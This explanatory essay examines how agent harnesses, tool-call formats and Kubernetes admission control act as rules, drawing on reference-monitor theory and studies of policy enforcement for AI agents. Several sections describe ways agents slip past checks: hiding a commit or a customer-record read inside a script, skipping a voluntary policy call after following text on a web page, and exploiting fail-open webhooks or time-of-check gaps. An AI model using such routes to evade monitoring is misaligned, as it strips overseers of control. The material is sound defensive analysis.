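# How open-source runtime interfaces become de facto rules for AI agents

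## What is a runtime interface, and how can it act as a rule?

A runtime interface is the agreed way for one running program to request an action from another. It defines which requests are possible, what information each request carries, and what responses can come back, including a refusal. Programmers mostly treat these choices as engineering, but they also determine, often by accident, which rules anyone can apply to the software on either side, because whoever checks a request can use only the information in it and any other information they have.

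A phone's location service is a small example of an interface acting as a rule. An app must request the phone's location from the operating system, which asks the owner for permission. In older versions of Android, Google's phone operating system, the app's developer decided how precise the location would be by requesting either precise or approximate location. Android Developers' *Approximate location* explains that Android 12 first let the owner grant approximate location when an app requested precise location. Before that, if a weather app requested precise location, the interface gave the owner no way to let it know their city but not their street, even though nobody had forbidden such a rule.

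Android can enforce only part of Google's current policy for location data. For apps built for Android 17, Google's *Minimum Scope* requires a special button wherever the app needs a precise location only once, and the operating system ends the access granted by that button when the user closes the session. The same policy bans developers from ever selling location data, but once the coordinates have reached a developer's server, the developer can pass them to a buyer without another request to Android. Google therefore relies on developers' declarations and its own review to enforce the ban.

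### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses actions and receives their results. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the loop, carries out the actions and asks the user for permission. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that the terms are still unsettled, and that some people use "harness" only for the execution loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The wider sense is more useful for discussing control, because permissions may be set in either part.

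Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness runs the function, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times before the user hears anything. Slightly simplified, a call to read a file looks like this:

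```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "shell",
  "arguments": {"command": "cat README.md", "workdir": "/home/anna/project"}
}
```

The harness has an enforcement point between receiving this call and executing it, where software or a person can examine the action and stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs what data a system may reach, from action control, which governs, at the moment the system acts, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. The tool call is the natural place for action control. Code there could refuse every command except `cat`, or refuse access to any directory outside the project.

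Other rules can't be checked from the same call. "Read customer files only for the purpose the customer agreed to" depends on the purpose of the read, and the call has no field for that. A check inside the harness may be able to guess the purpose from the conversation so far, but a tool on somebody else's server usually receives little beyond the name and the arguments. If the command were `bash release.sh`, the call would contain the script's name but not what the script does. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in a case where an agent writes a script and later runs it, and the script saves changes to the project's history without that action appearing in any tool call.

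Engineers leave things out of interfaces on purpose. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the harness calls every tool the same way, `execute(name, input) → string`, sending a name and an input and getting text back. The call is the same whether a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator does the work, so engineers can replace any of them without rewriting the rest. Anthropic compares this with the `read()` command in operating systems, which worked with the disk packs of the 1970s and works with solid-state drives today. Anything left out of such an interface can also stay out for decades.

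### Laws, de facto standards and technical limits

When people say that a protocol "requires" something, they may mean one of three things. A law creates a duty that courts can enforce. A de facto standard is a specification that people follow because others do, without a legal duty to. A technical limit makes an act impossible, or at least difficult, even for someone who doesn't intend to comply.

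Two American court cases about web scraping show how these differ. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. Crawler operators have long treated it as a convention. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had broken the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. The Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) quotes him calling the directives "merely requests", since a crawler can reach the page just by ignoring them. *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (MLex, 2025) highlights the comparison to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to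 a lawn either. Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations about industry practice regarding the files, but Stein refused permission in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

Reddit sued under the same statute over snippets of its content that appear in Google's search results, which Google protects from scrapers with a system called SearchGuard. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court accepted at the pleading stage that SearchGuard controls access, even though human visitors could still see the same material. The statute therefore supported a claim when something like a lock stood between the scraper and the material, but not when there was only a convention.

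A convention can come to limit what agents do even when no law requires it. If nearly every useful tool accepts requests in only one format, an agent that does not use that format cannot use those tools, whatever its builder thinks of the format.

### What "open" means here

The word "open" describes three arrangements that let outsiders do different things. Open-source code is a program whose licence lets anyone read, run, change and share it. An openly published specification is a document that describes how programs must interact, and anyone may write a program that follows it, including a closed-source one. The third arrangement is a specification that anyone may read, but that companies may use commercially only after joining the body that publishes it.

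Of the four historical precedents for agent interfaces, two are open-source programs and two are specifications that vendors build into their own products. The programs are Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, and Open Policy Agent, which checks whether a described action is allowed. The specifications are AUTOSAR, for software in cars, and OPC UA, for industrial machines. AUTOSAR requires membership for commercial use. Among the newer interfaces for agents, Codex has an open-source harness, and the Model Context Protocol, through which agents discover and call tools offered by other programs, is an openly published specification.

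In *The Code Is the Law*, Lessig (1999) valued open code for its transparency, because people who can read it can find out what controls are built in. But they can't always change it effectively on their own. An employer can add a missing check to a private copy of an open-source harness and the check will work in that copy, whereas adding a "purpose" field to a shared message format has no effect until the programs at the other end fill it in or act on it.

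### Design as regulation

The idea that design choices work as rules is older than AI agents. In *Lex Informatica*, Joel Reidenberg (1997) argued that law was only one source of rules about information, and that technological capabilities, network standards and system configurations also impose rules on everyone who takes part. He adapted the name from *lex mercatoria*, which Katyal (2022), in *Lex Reformatica*, describes as merchant-driven norms that developed in the Middle Ages outside local sovereign control. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to understand and encourage these technical rules, and he did not think technology would make governments irrelevant.

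The law professor Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), though Grimmelmann (2005) calls Reidenberg's article its most important precursor. Lessig described four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", his term in *The Laws of Cyberspace* (1998) for the world as a person finds it. Online, the architecture consists of code. One of the book's examples was the online service AOL, whose software let a member address at most 23 people at once, while the company could write to everybody. AOL therefore didn't need a rule against mass meetings.

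The internet's basic protocols are a more useful example of how rules are enforced. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig noted that these protocols move data between networks without identifying what the data contain or who really sent them. A government that bans a particular kind of speech, as Germany did with Nazi propaganda, needs both pieces of information to enforce its law. Lessig also insisted that this limitation was not permanent. Companies were already adding layers that identify users and label content, and the design of those layers mattered. A digital certificate could prove only that its holder was an adult, or it could also reveal the holder's name, address and all other personal details.

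### The objection from choice

Calling technology law may be an exaggeration, because people can choose it, configure it and discard it. *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000) is a review of Lessig's book that makes this objection. Post accepted that code regulates behaviour but rejected a premise behind Lessig's alarm, that commerce pushes everyone towards a single architecture. If many architectures compete, users can pick the one whose rules they prefer. Bookshops, for example, let customers browse without any law requiring it, because customers like browsing and can go to another shop. Post also used the example of English, which develops well enough without a government body directing it, even though its grammar constrains everyone who speaks it.

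Evidence from agents gives the objection some support. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes harnesses with layered settings, in which users set preferences, project settings determine which commands need approval, and organisations impose limits that no project can override.

The same agent can therefore work under different policies in different companies with no change to the model, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

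However, configuration only lets people choose among options that somebody has built. An employer can switch on "ask before running a command" because the harness has access to the commands. "Ask before spending more than 100 euros" works only if the check has access to the price. Defaults and old software limit the choice further. Android's approximate-location option does not appear for apps built for earlier versions, so owners got it one app at a time, as developers updated their apps. 9to5Google complained that even then, basically no apps supported it.

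Dependence on other people matters more than defaults do. A company can replace its own harness, but it cannot on its own change the format in which thousands of other people's tools expect to receive calls. Post conceded something similar about language, where each speaker gains from using the rules that others use. An interface becomes a chokepoint when so many actions must pass through it that its design limits the rules everyone can enforce. Whether a given interface has reached that point is a question of fact, and Post is right about interfaces that users can easily go around.

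### A claim that evidence could overturn

The argument is that people will rarely enforce a rule if the common interface lacks the information, or the power to stop an action, needed to enforce it, whatever the law or the company's policy says. Enforcing a rule here means preventing breaches, or detecting them afterwards often enough that breaking the rule has consequences.

Anyone can try this on a particular rule, such as "Run the full test suite before committing" (committing means recording a change in the project's history). Enforcing it requires knowing which command runs the tests, whether it ran and passed, and whether the code has changed since. It also requires a way to block the commit. The claim applies only if the interface lacks some of this, and it predicts that the rule will then mostly stay a request to the model.

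Zheng and colleagues measured how demanding such rules are.

Zheng and colleagues identified 2,116 statements in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects had written for their agents, and 64% of them were rules that required, forbade or set conditions on an action. About 17% of those rules concerned only reasoning or style, such as explaining a change before making it, which the operating system cannot observe. Another 16% depended on the order of several events or on where data had come from, so checking one action at a time cannot determine whether an agent followed them. Of the rules that a system could observe, only 26% spelled out every command and path they needed. Language models did most of the labelling, and human reviewers checked a sample of 100 statements. The figures do not measure how often anyone enforces the rules.

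The same work also provides evidence against a simple version of the claim. ActPlane checks actions in the core of the operating system instead of at the tool call, so it can detect a commit hidden inside a script. In the team's benchmark, it resolved two to three times as many violations as the alternatives, which included filters on tool calls, and slowed agents by about 2%. A capability missing from one interface may therefore exist in a lower one. If companies widely adopt such layers, the tool call will not be the interface that limits them.

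A rule that worked without technical support from the interface would count against the claim more directly. This would be the case if Google, using only declarations, audits and the threat of removal from its store, reliably caught developers who sell location data. Unused controls, like the approximate-location option, are not counterexamples, because the claim is not that people will enforce every rule an interface permits.

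The claim that an interface can act as a rule would also be weaker if maintainers added missing fields within months of somebody needing them, because the interface would then hardly have been a constraint. Early evidence from agents suggests that repair can be slower. A2A, a protocol through which agents communicate with one another, explicitly allows extensions, yet *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) found that after more than six months nobody had proposed one for governance functions such as escalating a decision to a human. This evidence is limited, because six months is a short time in which to judge a standard.

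## What decides which rules can be enforced at all?

Security researchers studied which rules one program can enforce on another long before AI agents existed. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might write a program to take control of the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a defence called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user may do.

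Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this checking. Programs must not be able to tamper with it, and it must run on every attempt. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works.

A Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635, failed these requirements. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but a program that needed input or output had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor would technically have solved this, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson did not think such tests could prove a system safe, since a team that fails to break in has shown only that it didn't find a way.

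A monitor can meet all three requirements and still be unable to enforce a particular rule. Researchers worked out why mathematically about thirty years later.

### Stopping, changing and only watching

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) treats a running program as a sequence of steps. A monitor checks each step and halts the program just before a forbidden one. The monitor has access to the program's earlier steps, but not to what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

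Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. If a run breaks a safety property, some finite beginning of that run already breaks it, and nothing later can undo the violation. "Never open this file" is a safety property, but "Every customer who pays is eventually served" is not, because a customer who hasn't been served yet might still be served later. A monitor can block everything a seller does except serving a customer who has paid, but it can't make the seller serve them, since halting the seller would leave the customer unserved.

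Rules about leaks are even harder to enforce, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different, and a single run does not contain that information. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider pointed out that a stricter rule also stops harmless runs, and that the strictest possible rule would stop every run.

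A monitor that can change a program's actions can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the program. Suppose a program must write a ledger entry after every payment. A monitor that can only halt the program can let the payment through, but can't force the program to write the entry. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment back until the program tries to write the entry, and then release both. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that monitors able to hold back and insert actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

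The proof treats the sequence of actions that the program attempts as fixed. But an AI agent chooses each action after reading the result of the last one. A harness that holds back a payment has to return some result to the model in the meantime, and that result may change what the agent does next.

Being a safety property isn't enough to make a rule enforceable either, because the monitor may be unable to prevent the event that breaks it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separated the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. They compared two rules:

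- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. A monitor can enforce this rule. It can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can observe both and refuse the login.
- The system must deliver whatever a user requests within three units of time. A monitor can't enforce this rule, because the event that breaks it is a tick of the clock.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as events arrive. Basin and colleagues showed that a computer can determine in advance whether a monitor could enforce a rule that such a machine can express. They also proved that no procedure can do this for every rule written in a richer kind of grammar.

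### Two histories that look the same

A short argument covers missing information of every kind. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and let view(*h*) be the part of it that the enforcement point has received and kept. When an agent proposes an action *a*, the verdict can depend only on these two things:

```
verdict = f(view(h), a)
```

Suppose the rule permits *a* after one history, *h₁*, and forbids it after another, *h₂*, but both histories look the same to the enforcement point, so view(*h₁*) = view(*h₂*). The enforcement point must then give the same verdict in both cases. If it allows *a*, it lets a violation through after *h₂*, and if it blocks *a*, it refuses a permitted action after *h₁*.

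Nothing inside *f* can avoid this when the two histories look exactly alike to it. Choosing at random only spreads the mistakes over both histories. Using a more capable language model as the judge would not help either, unless its input differs between them. Often it does. For example, an email that mentions a customer by name suggests that the agent has read the customer's record, which lets a judge make a reasonable guess.

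Two histories can look the same to an enforcement point because an event never reached it or because it did not keep a record of the event. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) gives a small example of lost information. A rule permits four actions in the order *a, b, c, d* or *b, a, d, c*, and a monitor records which actions have happened but not their order. After the first two actions, its record is {*a, b*} in either case. To permit both orders, it must allow either *c* or *d* next, so it also allows *a, b, d, c*, which the rule forbids.

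Fong also showed that this limited memory is enough for several rules that organisations use. One is the "Chinese Wall" rule, which bars a consultant who has seen one company's files from seeing those of a competitor. Enforcing it requires a record of which files the consultant has opened, but not the order in which they were opened. An enforcement point therefore needs to keep only the details of the history that affect what the rule allows.

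### An automaton for one email rule

Consider the rule "send no outside email after reading a customer record". Schneider used an almost identical one, which forbids sending a message after reading a file. An automaton with two states can enforce it:

| State | Agent reads a customer record | Agent sends an outside email | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | allow, move to Exposed | allow, stay in Clean | allow, stay in Clean |
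| Exposed | allow, stay in Exposed | block | allow, stay in Exposed |

Suppose an agent reads a product manual and then emails a supplier. The next day, in a new session, it reads a customer record and sends the supplier the same email. The rule permits the first email and forbids the second.

When all events are visible, the automaton handles both cases correctly. It stays in Clean after the agent reads the manual, so it allows the email, but it moves to Exposed after the agent reads the customer record, so it blocks the email.

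A script can hide the read. If the agent runs `bash report.sh` and the script opens the customer record, the automaton receives only the script's name, so it classes the call as "anything else", stays in Clean and allows the email. It could instead treat every script as a possible read, but then it would also block the email after a script that had opened only the manual. A check in the operating system might be able to tell the two scripts apart.

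In the final case, the enforcement point can again examine the read, and it allows it, but it keeps no record of it. When the email arrives, the enforcement point can examine only the email, which is the same on both mornings.

| What the enforcement point has | State after the manual | State after the customer record | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events, with memory | Clean | Exposed | allow the first, block the second |
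| The read hidden in a script | Clean | Clean | the same for both |
| All events, no memory | none | none | the same for both |

The enforcement point never has to prevent the read, so a log entry would be enough if it arrived before the email was sent. But the enforcement point must be able to stop the email and every other way of sending information outside. Schneider warned that a program may contain many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that whoever writes the rule has to find them all. For example, an agent might put the customer's details in a meeting invitation to an outsider or in a web address that it visits.

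Even with full visibility, the rule only approximates the company's goal of keeping customer data inside. It blocks a lunch order if the agent has read a customer record that morning. It allows a leak if the agent saves the record to a file and a new session, which starts in Clean, emails that file outside the company.

### Applying the theory to agents

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled *Policies on Paths*, applied this reasoning to companies that run many agents. They defined a policy as a function that estimates, before each action, how likely the action is to break a rule:

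```
π(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared state) → a number from 0 to 1
```

The path is the list of steps the agent has completed, with their inputs and outputs. The shared state holds facts about other agents. A bank might need this shared state to stop a trading agent from learning about a secret deal through an advisory agent, even though each stays within its own permissions. The function must return the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

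A list of permitted tools is a special case of this function:

```
π = 0 if the tool is on this agent's list
π = 1 otherwise
```

The list doesn't account for the path of earlier actions, the arguments of the call, or the shared state. An agent with permission to read customer records and to send email can therefore do both in any order. The list does prevent an agent without the email tool from sending email through that tool, but like the email automaton without memory, it can't make permission depend on what the agent did before.

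A system can take the path into account without storing all of it. Kaptein and colleagues found that a few running values were enough for all their example policies, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent had touched and whether a person had given approval. These values serve the same purpose as the automaton's two states.

The paper also separates enforced checks from voluntary ones, in which the agent itself calls the policy engine and can choose not to. Only enforced checks can guarantee anything. If an agent sends an email without calling the policy engine, the engine can't block it, however good it is. The agent might skip the call because it forgot an instruction or because it followed text on a web page. Instructions in the prompt have the same weakness. They make violations less likely but can't prevent them. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it reports no experiments.

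Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested Sapien, a system whose rules can depend on the results of an agent's earlier tool calls. Before the agent starts a task, a language model writes a policy using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted by an attacker can't influence it. Sapien then turns the policy into an automaton that can store the results of earlier calls. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, a list of permitted tools would have to allow payments of any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to look up the transactions first, then allow a payment only if the recipient and amount match a transaction it found.

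A list of permitted tools can also block too much. In one test task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model that wrote the list of permitted tools left out sending email because the user hadn't mentioned it, so the agent failed when the to-do list required a reply. Sapien delayed that part of its policy until the agent had read the to-do list, then allowed it to email only the person who had sent the list.

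To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent, and looked for any sequence of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They used two benchmarks, AgentDojo with mostly short tasks and Toolathlon with longer ones:

| | AgentDojo (949 attacks, four models) | Toolathlon (212 attacks, one model) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by a list of permitted tools | 83–87% | 32% |
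| Blocked by Sapien | 93–95% | 65% |

A list works only when the attack needs a tool that the task does not. The team wrote the Toolathlon attacks to misuse the tools each task required, so the list did much worse there. Agents under Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted agents, though the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien missed on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text. One attacker wanted a summary of interview feedback to strongly recommend a rejected job candidate. An agent can write an honest summary or a false one with the same tool and to the same file, so the check would have to judge the text to tell them apart. Sapien can use a language model for such judgments, but the team assumed that the attacker could fool the model. They also removed a tool that ran any Python code the agent wrote, because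 checking the tool's arguments can't establish what the code will do. Sapien could perform worse with agents that depend on such tools.

Strict rules for combining tools can block most combinations. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Chris Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) tested a system that decides before a session starts which tools an agent may use together. By default, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any of them handles. With 16 policies covering 32 tools, this blocked 79% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of triples. A second mode, which instead tracks the most sensitive data in the session, blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures count combinations of policies, so they don't measure how much useful work either mode would prevent.

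### Between the check and the action

A correct verdict can become wrong if something changes before the action takes place. Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" problem. Suppose the enforcement point allows an email to an internal mailing list because all its members are employees. If somebody adds an outside address to the list before the mail server delivers the email, an outsider will receive it. Likewise, somebody can edit `report.sh` after a person has approved it but before the harness runs it.

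*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways for an approval to go out of date. The evidence behind it may expire, the company may replace the policy, or the approval may cover an earlier version of the action. In their design, an approval leads to a permit for one action with every detail specified. The component that carries out the action checks the permit again just before acting, and can use it only once. In each of 100 trials on financial transfers, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permit, and exactly one succeeded.

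If the permit contains only the mailing list's address, the email still reaches the outsider. To prevent this, the permit would have to include the list's members, or the mail server would have to check them when it sends the email. Wu and colleagues also say that their design can't ensure that every route to the action requires a permit, or that the component does exactly what the permit describes. Both depend on how someone installs the system.

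### Four tests for an enforcement point

The same four things determine whether an enforcement point can enforce a given rule in a server cluster, a car or an agent's harness.

1. What does it see? List every fact that the rule depends on, and find the field or event that carries it. If the fact is missing, a better policy engine won't supply it.
2. What can it stop? The event that completes a violation has to wait for the verdict, and the action that runs afterwards has to be the one that the enforcement point examined.
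3. What does it remember? It has to keep enough to tell apart the histories that the rule treats differently. If the rule covers several sessions or several agents, its memory has to cover them too.
4. Can anyone skip it? Look for other routes to the same effect, settings that switch the check off, and ways to tamper with it. If the agent has to choose to ask for permission, the answer is yes.

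## How did Kubernetes admission control become the place where cluster rules are enforced?

Kubernetes runs software on a group of servers called a cluster. The software comes in containers, isolated packages that share their server's operating system. To start containers, a user sends the cluster's API server a description of a pod, which is one or more containers that run together on one server. The API server stores the description in a database called etcd. Kubernetes then chooses a server for the pod, and a program on that server, the kubelet, starts the containers.

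Admission control checks a pod's description just before Kubernetes stores it in its database. Since a pod normally starts only after its description is stored, this check can stop it from running. Most policy enforcement in Kubernetes now happens at this step, according to *KEP-5793*, a Kubernetes design proposal from 2026.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Anna, a developer, asks for this pod:

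```yaml
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: report-job
  namespace: sales
spec:
  containers:
  - name: main
    image: example.com/report:1.4
    securityContext:
      privileged: true
```

The last line makes the container privileged. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* warns that privileged pods "disable most security mechanisms", so a program inside one can take control of the server and access the data of everything else running on it.

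The API server first establishes who sent the request. Authentication modules examine a certificate or token, and if none accepts it, the server rejects the request. Anna's token is valid, so the later stages receive her username.

Authorisation comes next. Most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC), in which an administrator lists what each user may do with each kind of object. The authorisation modules decide from roughly this summary, in which the namespace is a named section of the cluster:

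```
user: anna    action: create    object: pods    namespace: sales
```

If Anna deletes `privileged: true` from her description, the summary doesn't change, so RBAC has to treat a simple web server the same as a container that controls the machine. As Sable wrote in *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation*, "a Pod is a Pod is a Pod". A cleverer authorisation rule wouldn't help, because the two requests look the same at this stage.

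Admission controllers, by contrast, receive the whole description. The Kubernetes documentation describes two phases. Mutating controllers run first and may change the description. For example, one that is on by default lets a pod stay assigned to an unresponsive server for five minutes. Validating controllers then accept or refuse the result, but can't change it. If validating controllers ran first, a mutating controller could make a pod privileged after they had approved it.

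If Anna's company has a rule against privileged containers, a validating controller finds `privileged: true`, and the API server returns an error to Anna without storing the description in the database. Without such a rule, the API server checks that the description is well formed and stores it, and a kubelet starts the container.

The two stages also combine rules differently. According to the Kubernetes guide to API access, a request passes authorisation if any one module approves it, but any single admission controller can reject it. A security team can therefore add an admission rule without studying everyone else's, because no other rule can overturn its refusal.

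### PodSecurityPolicy and why it failed

Kubernetes 1.0 was released on 10 July 2015 with almost no control of this kind. Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy*, a history of the feature, mentions only an experimental plugin that blocked some of the dangerous settings. Red Hat's OpenShift, a commercial platform that uses Kubernetes, already had a more flexible system. After nine months of discussion, a stripped-down version of that system was added to Kubernetes in February 2016 as PodSecurityPolicy. In May, developers added a controller to enforce it, and version 1.3 followed about two months later.

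An administrator could now write a policy such as "no privileged containers". The first version of the controller did not consider who was making a request. In November 2016 developers added an authorisation mechanism that let administrators apply different policies to different users. According to Sable, they did this so that permission to create a pod would not mean "root on every cluster node", where root is the account with full control of a machine.

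The maintainers deprecated PodSecurityPolicy in version 1.21 (2021) and removed it in version 1.25 (2022). It had never become a stable feature.

PodSecurityPolicy's authorisation model was part of the problem. A pod passed if either the person creating it or the pod's service account, the identity under which the pod runs, had permission to use a policy that allowed it. If Anna could use only a strict policy, but her pod's service account could use one that allowed privileged containers, her pod could still run one. Sable wrote that the model confused nearly everyone who tried it, and that administrators easily granted broader permissions than they intended.

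Switching on PodSecurityPolicy in a working cluster was also risky. If no policy existed, the API server refused every pod, so an administrator had to write policies for all the cluster's software in advance. There was no audit mode to record what a policy would refuse without refusing it, so an administrator who forgot a program would probably find out when it failed to start. For the same reasons, the maintainers could never turn PodSecurityPolicy on by default. Because it was optional, they tested it too little, and other features often broke it.

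The maintainers concluded that they couldn't fix these problems without breaking clusters that already used the feature. They built a replacement instead.

### Three ready-made levels

Experience with PodSecurityPolicy had shown that most users cared about only two or three policies. The maintainers wrote these themselves and called them the Pod Security Standards:

| Level | What it forbids | Intended for |
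|---|---|---|
| Privileged | nothing | system software that trusted administrators manage |
| Baseline | privileged containers, use of the server's own network, access to the server's own directories, and other known ways to gain control | ordinary applications |
| Restricted | everything Baseline forbids, as well as running as root, gaining privileges after starting, and nearly all special Linux permissions | security-critical applications and less trusted users |

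An administrator chooses a level by labeling a namespace. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* defines three modes for the new controller of the same name. In `enforce` mode, the controller refuses a pod that breaks the rules. In `audit` mode it admits the pod and records the violation in the audit log, and in `warn` mode it admits the pod and warns the user. Each mode can have its own level, so a company can enforce Baseline while logging violations of Restricted.

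The modes also check different objects. Many users never create pods directly. Instead, they create a workload object containing a template, and Kubernetes makes pods from it. `enforce` applies only to the pods, so the API server can accept a template and later refuse every pod made from it. Kubernetes applies the other two modes to the template as well, to catch violations earlier. An administrator can also exempt usernames, and the controller then skips all three modes for them, including the logging.

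Pod Security Admission reached beta in version 1.23, in December 2021, and became stable in version 1.25. It is on by default but restricts nothing until somebody chooses a level. A sample configuration in *Technology Preview*, part of the documentation for the open-source cloud platform StarlingX, sets the default for all three modes to "privileged".

There are too few levels to express some reasonable rules. For example, a program that collects a server's logs may need access to one of the server's directories. Baseline forbids all such access, while Privileged allows the program to do anything. The maintainers chose not to add a level in between because the extra privileges that programs need vary too much, so they leave such cases to custom rules.

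Some clusters run risky containers in a sandbox that separates them from the server's operating system, so extra privileges do less harm there. Another sensible rule would allow those privileges only inside a sandbox, but the pod description has no standard field to mark a pod as sandboxed. The maintainers therefore can't put the rule into a standard for everyone, though a company that knows which sandboxing software it uses can write it for its own clusters.

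### Letting an outside program decide

The maintainers could keep the built-in levels simple because companies could already add their own checks through admission webhooks. An admission webhook is a program that the API server contacts over the network for a decision. *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)*, a conference talk, dates the two current kinds, validating and mutating, to version 1.9, after a forerunner in 1.7. Open Policy Agent and Kyverno, two well-known policy engines, connect to Kubernetes through webhooks.

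For Anna's pod, the webhook would receive something like this, slightly simplified:

```json
{
  "operation": "CREATE",
  "userInfo": {"username": "anna", "groups": ["developers"]},
  "object": {"kind": "Pod", "spec": "(the full description)"},
  "oldObject": null
}
```

The webhook's reply needs little more than an identifier and `"allowed": true` or `"allowed": false`. Developers can base the decision on anything they can program. A sample reply in Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* refuses a request because it is Tuesday and the user's name starts with A.

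The message contains the current request and, for an update, the object's previous version. It doesn't contain the user's earlier requests, so a rule that depends on them needs a webhook that keeps its own records. Those records can become wrong. For example, a webhook that counts the pods it approves will have too high a count if another webhook then refuses one of them or the API server loses power before storing it. The documentation therefore tells developers to correct the records regularly against the actual state of the cluster.

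A webhook may also fail to respond. The API server waits ten seconds by default and thirty at most, then follows the webhook's failure policy. Under `Fail`, the default, it rejects the request, which is called "failing closed". Under `Ignore`, it lets the request continue without the check, which is called "failing open".

Failing closed preserves the rule, but a webhook outage can then become a cluster outage. Suppose a webhook has to approve every new pod and itself runs in a pod. If that pod crashes, Kubernetes can't start a replacement, because no webhook is left to approve it. An administrator can avoid this deadlock by exempting the webhook's own namespace, but the rule then doesn't apply there.

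Styra, the company that created Open Policy Agent, recommends the opposite setting in *Fail Open Mitigation*. It advises customers to let webhooks that cover all kinds of objects fail open, and to use monitoring to find whatever got in during the failure. This keeps the cluster working but replaces prevention with detection. A privileged container can do damage before anyone reads the alert, and an attacker who can overload the webhook can choose when the check is missing.

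Other settings determine which requests reach a webhook. An administrator can limit a webhook to objects with a certain label, but a user who can change the label can avoid the check. Kubernetes also offers some objects under several versions of its API. If a webhook uses `Exact` matching and its rule names only one version, a user can bypass the webhook by sending the same object under another version. The default setting, `Equivalent`, prevents this.

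### Policies inside the API server

Many rules, including the one against privileged containers, depend only on information in the request. Kubernetes later added support for writing such rules as policies in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. The API server evaluates the conditions itself, so no separate program has to stay available. According to *native admission policy* (younsl, 2025), policies for refusing requests became stable in version 1.30, and policies for changing them reached beta in 1.34.

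The core of a CEL policy that would stop Anna's pod fits on one line. This version appears in *KEP-5793*:

```
!object.spec.containers.exists(c, c.securityContext.privileged == true)
```

This line is meant to stop any container in the pod from having `privileged` set to true. It works as a short illustration but is incomplete as a security rule, because it doesn't check init containers, which run before the main ones, or ephemeral containers, which people add for debugging. The pod's description keeps these in separate lists. A fuller example from the Kubernetes team joins all three lists before looking for the setting. It also allows for containers that leave the setting out, as most harmless ones do. The request contained all the information needed in both cases, but the person writing the rule had to know every place where the setting could appear.

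CEL policies can't contact other services, so a rule that depends on a vulnerability scanner's latest result for a container image, for example, would still need a webhook.

### What admission control does not cover

The Kubernetes documentation is frank about the limits of admission control. It lists several ways around the API server, as well as requests that go through the server without reaching the admission stage:

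| Not covered | Reason |
|---|---|
| Reading stored objects | Requests to get, list or watch objects skip admission |
| Containers that are already running | Admission acts only on requests to the API server |
| Static pods | A kubelet starts these from files on its own server or from a web address |
| Commands sent directly to a kubelet | They don't pass through the API server |
| Direct changes to etcd | They don't pass through the API server |
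| Direct use of the software that starts containers | It doesn't pass through the API server |
| Changes to admission policies set through the API | The API server doesn't apply such policies to their own configuration |

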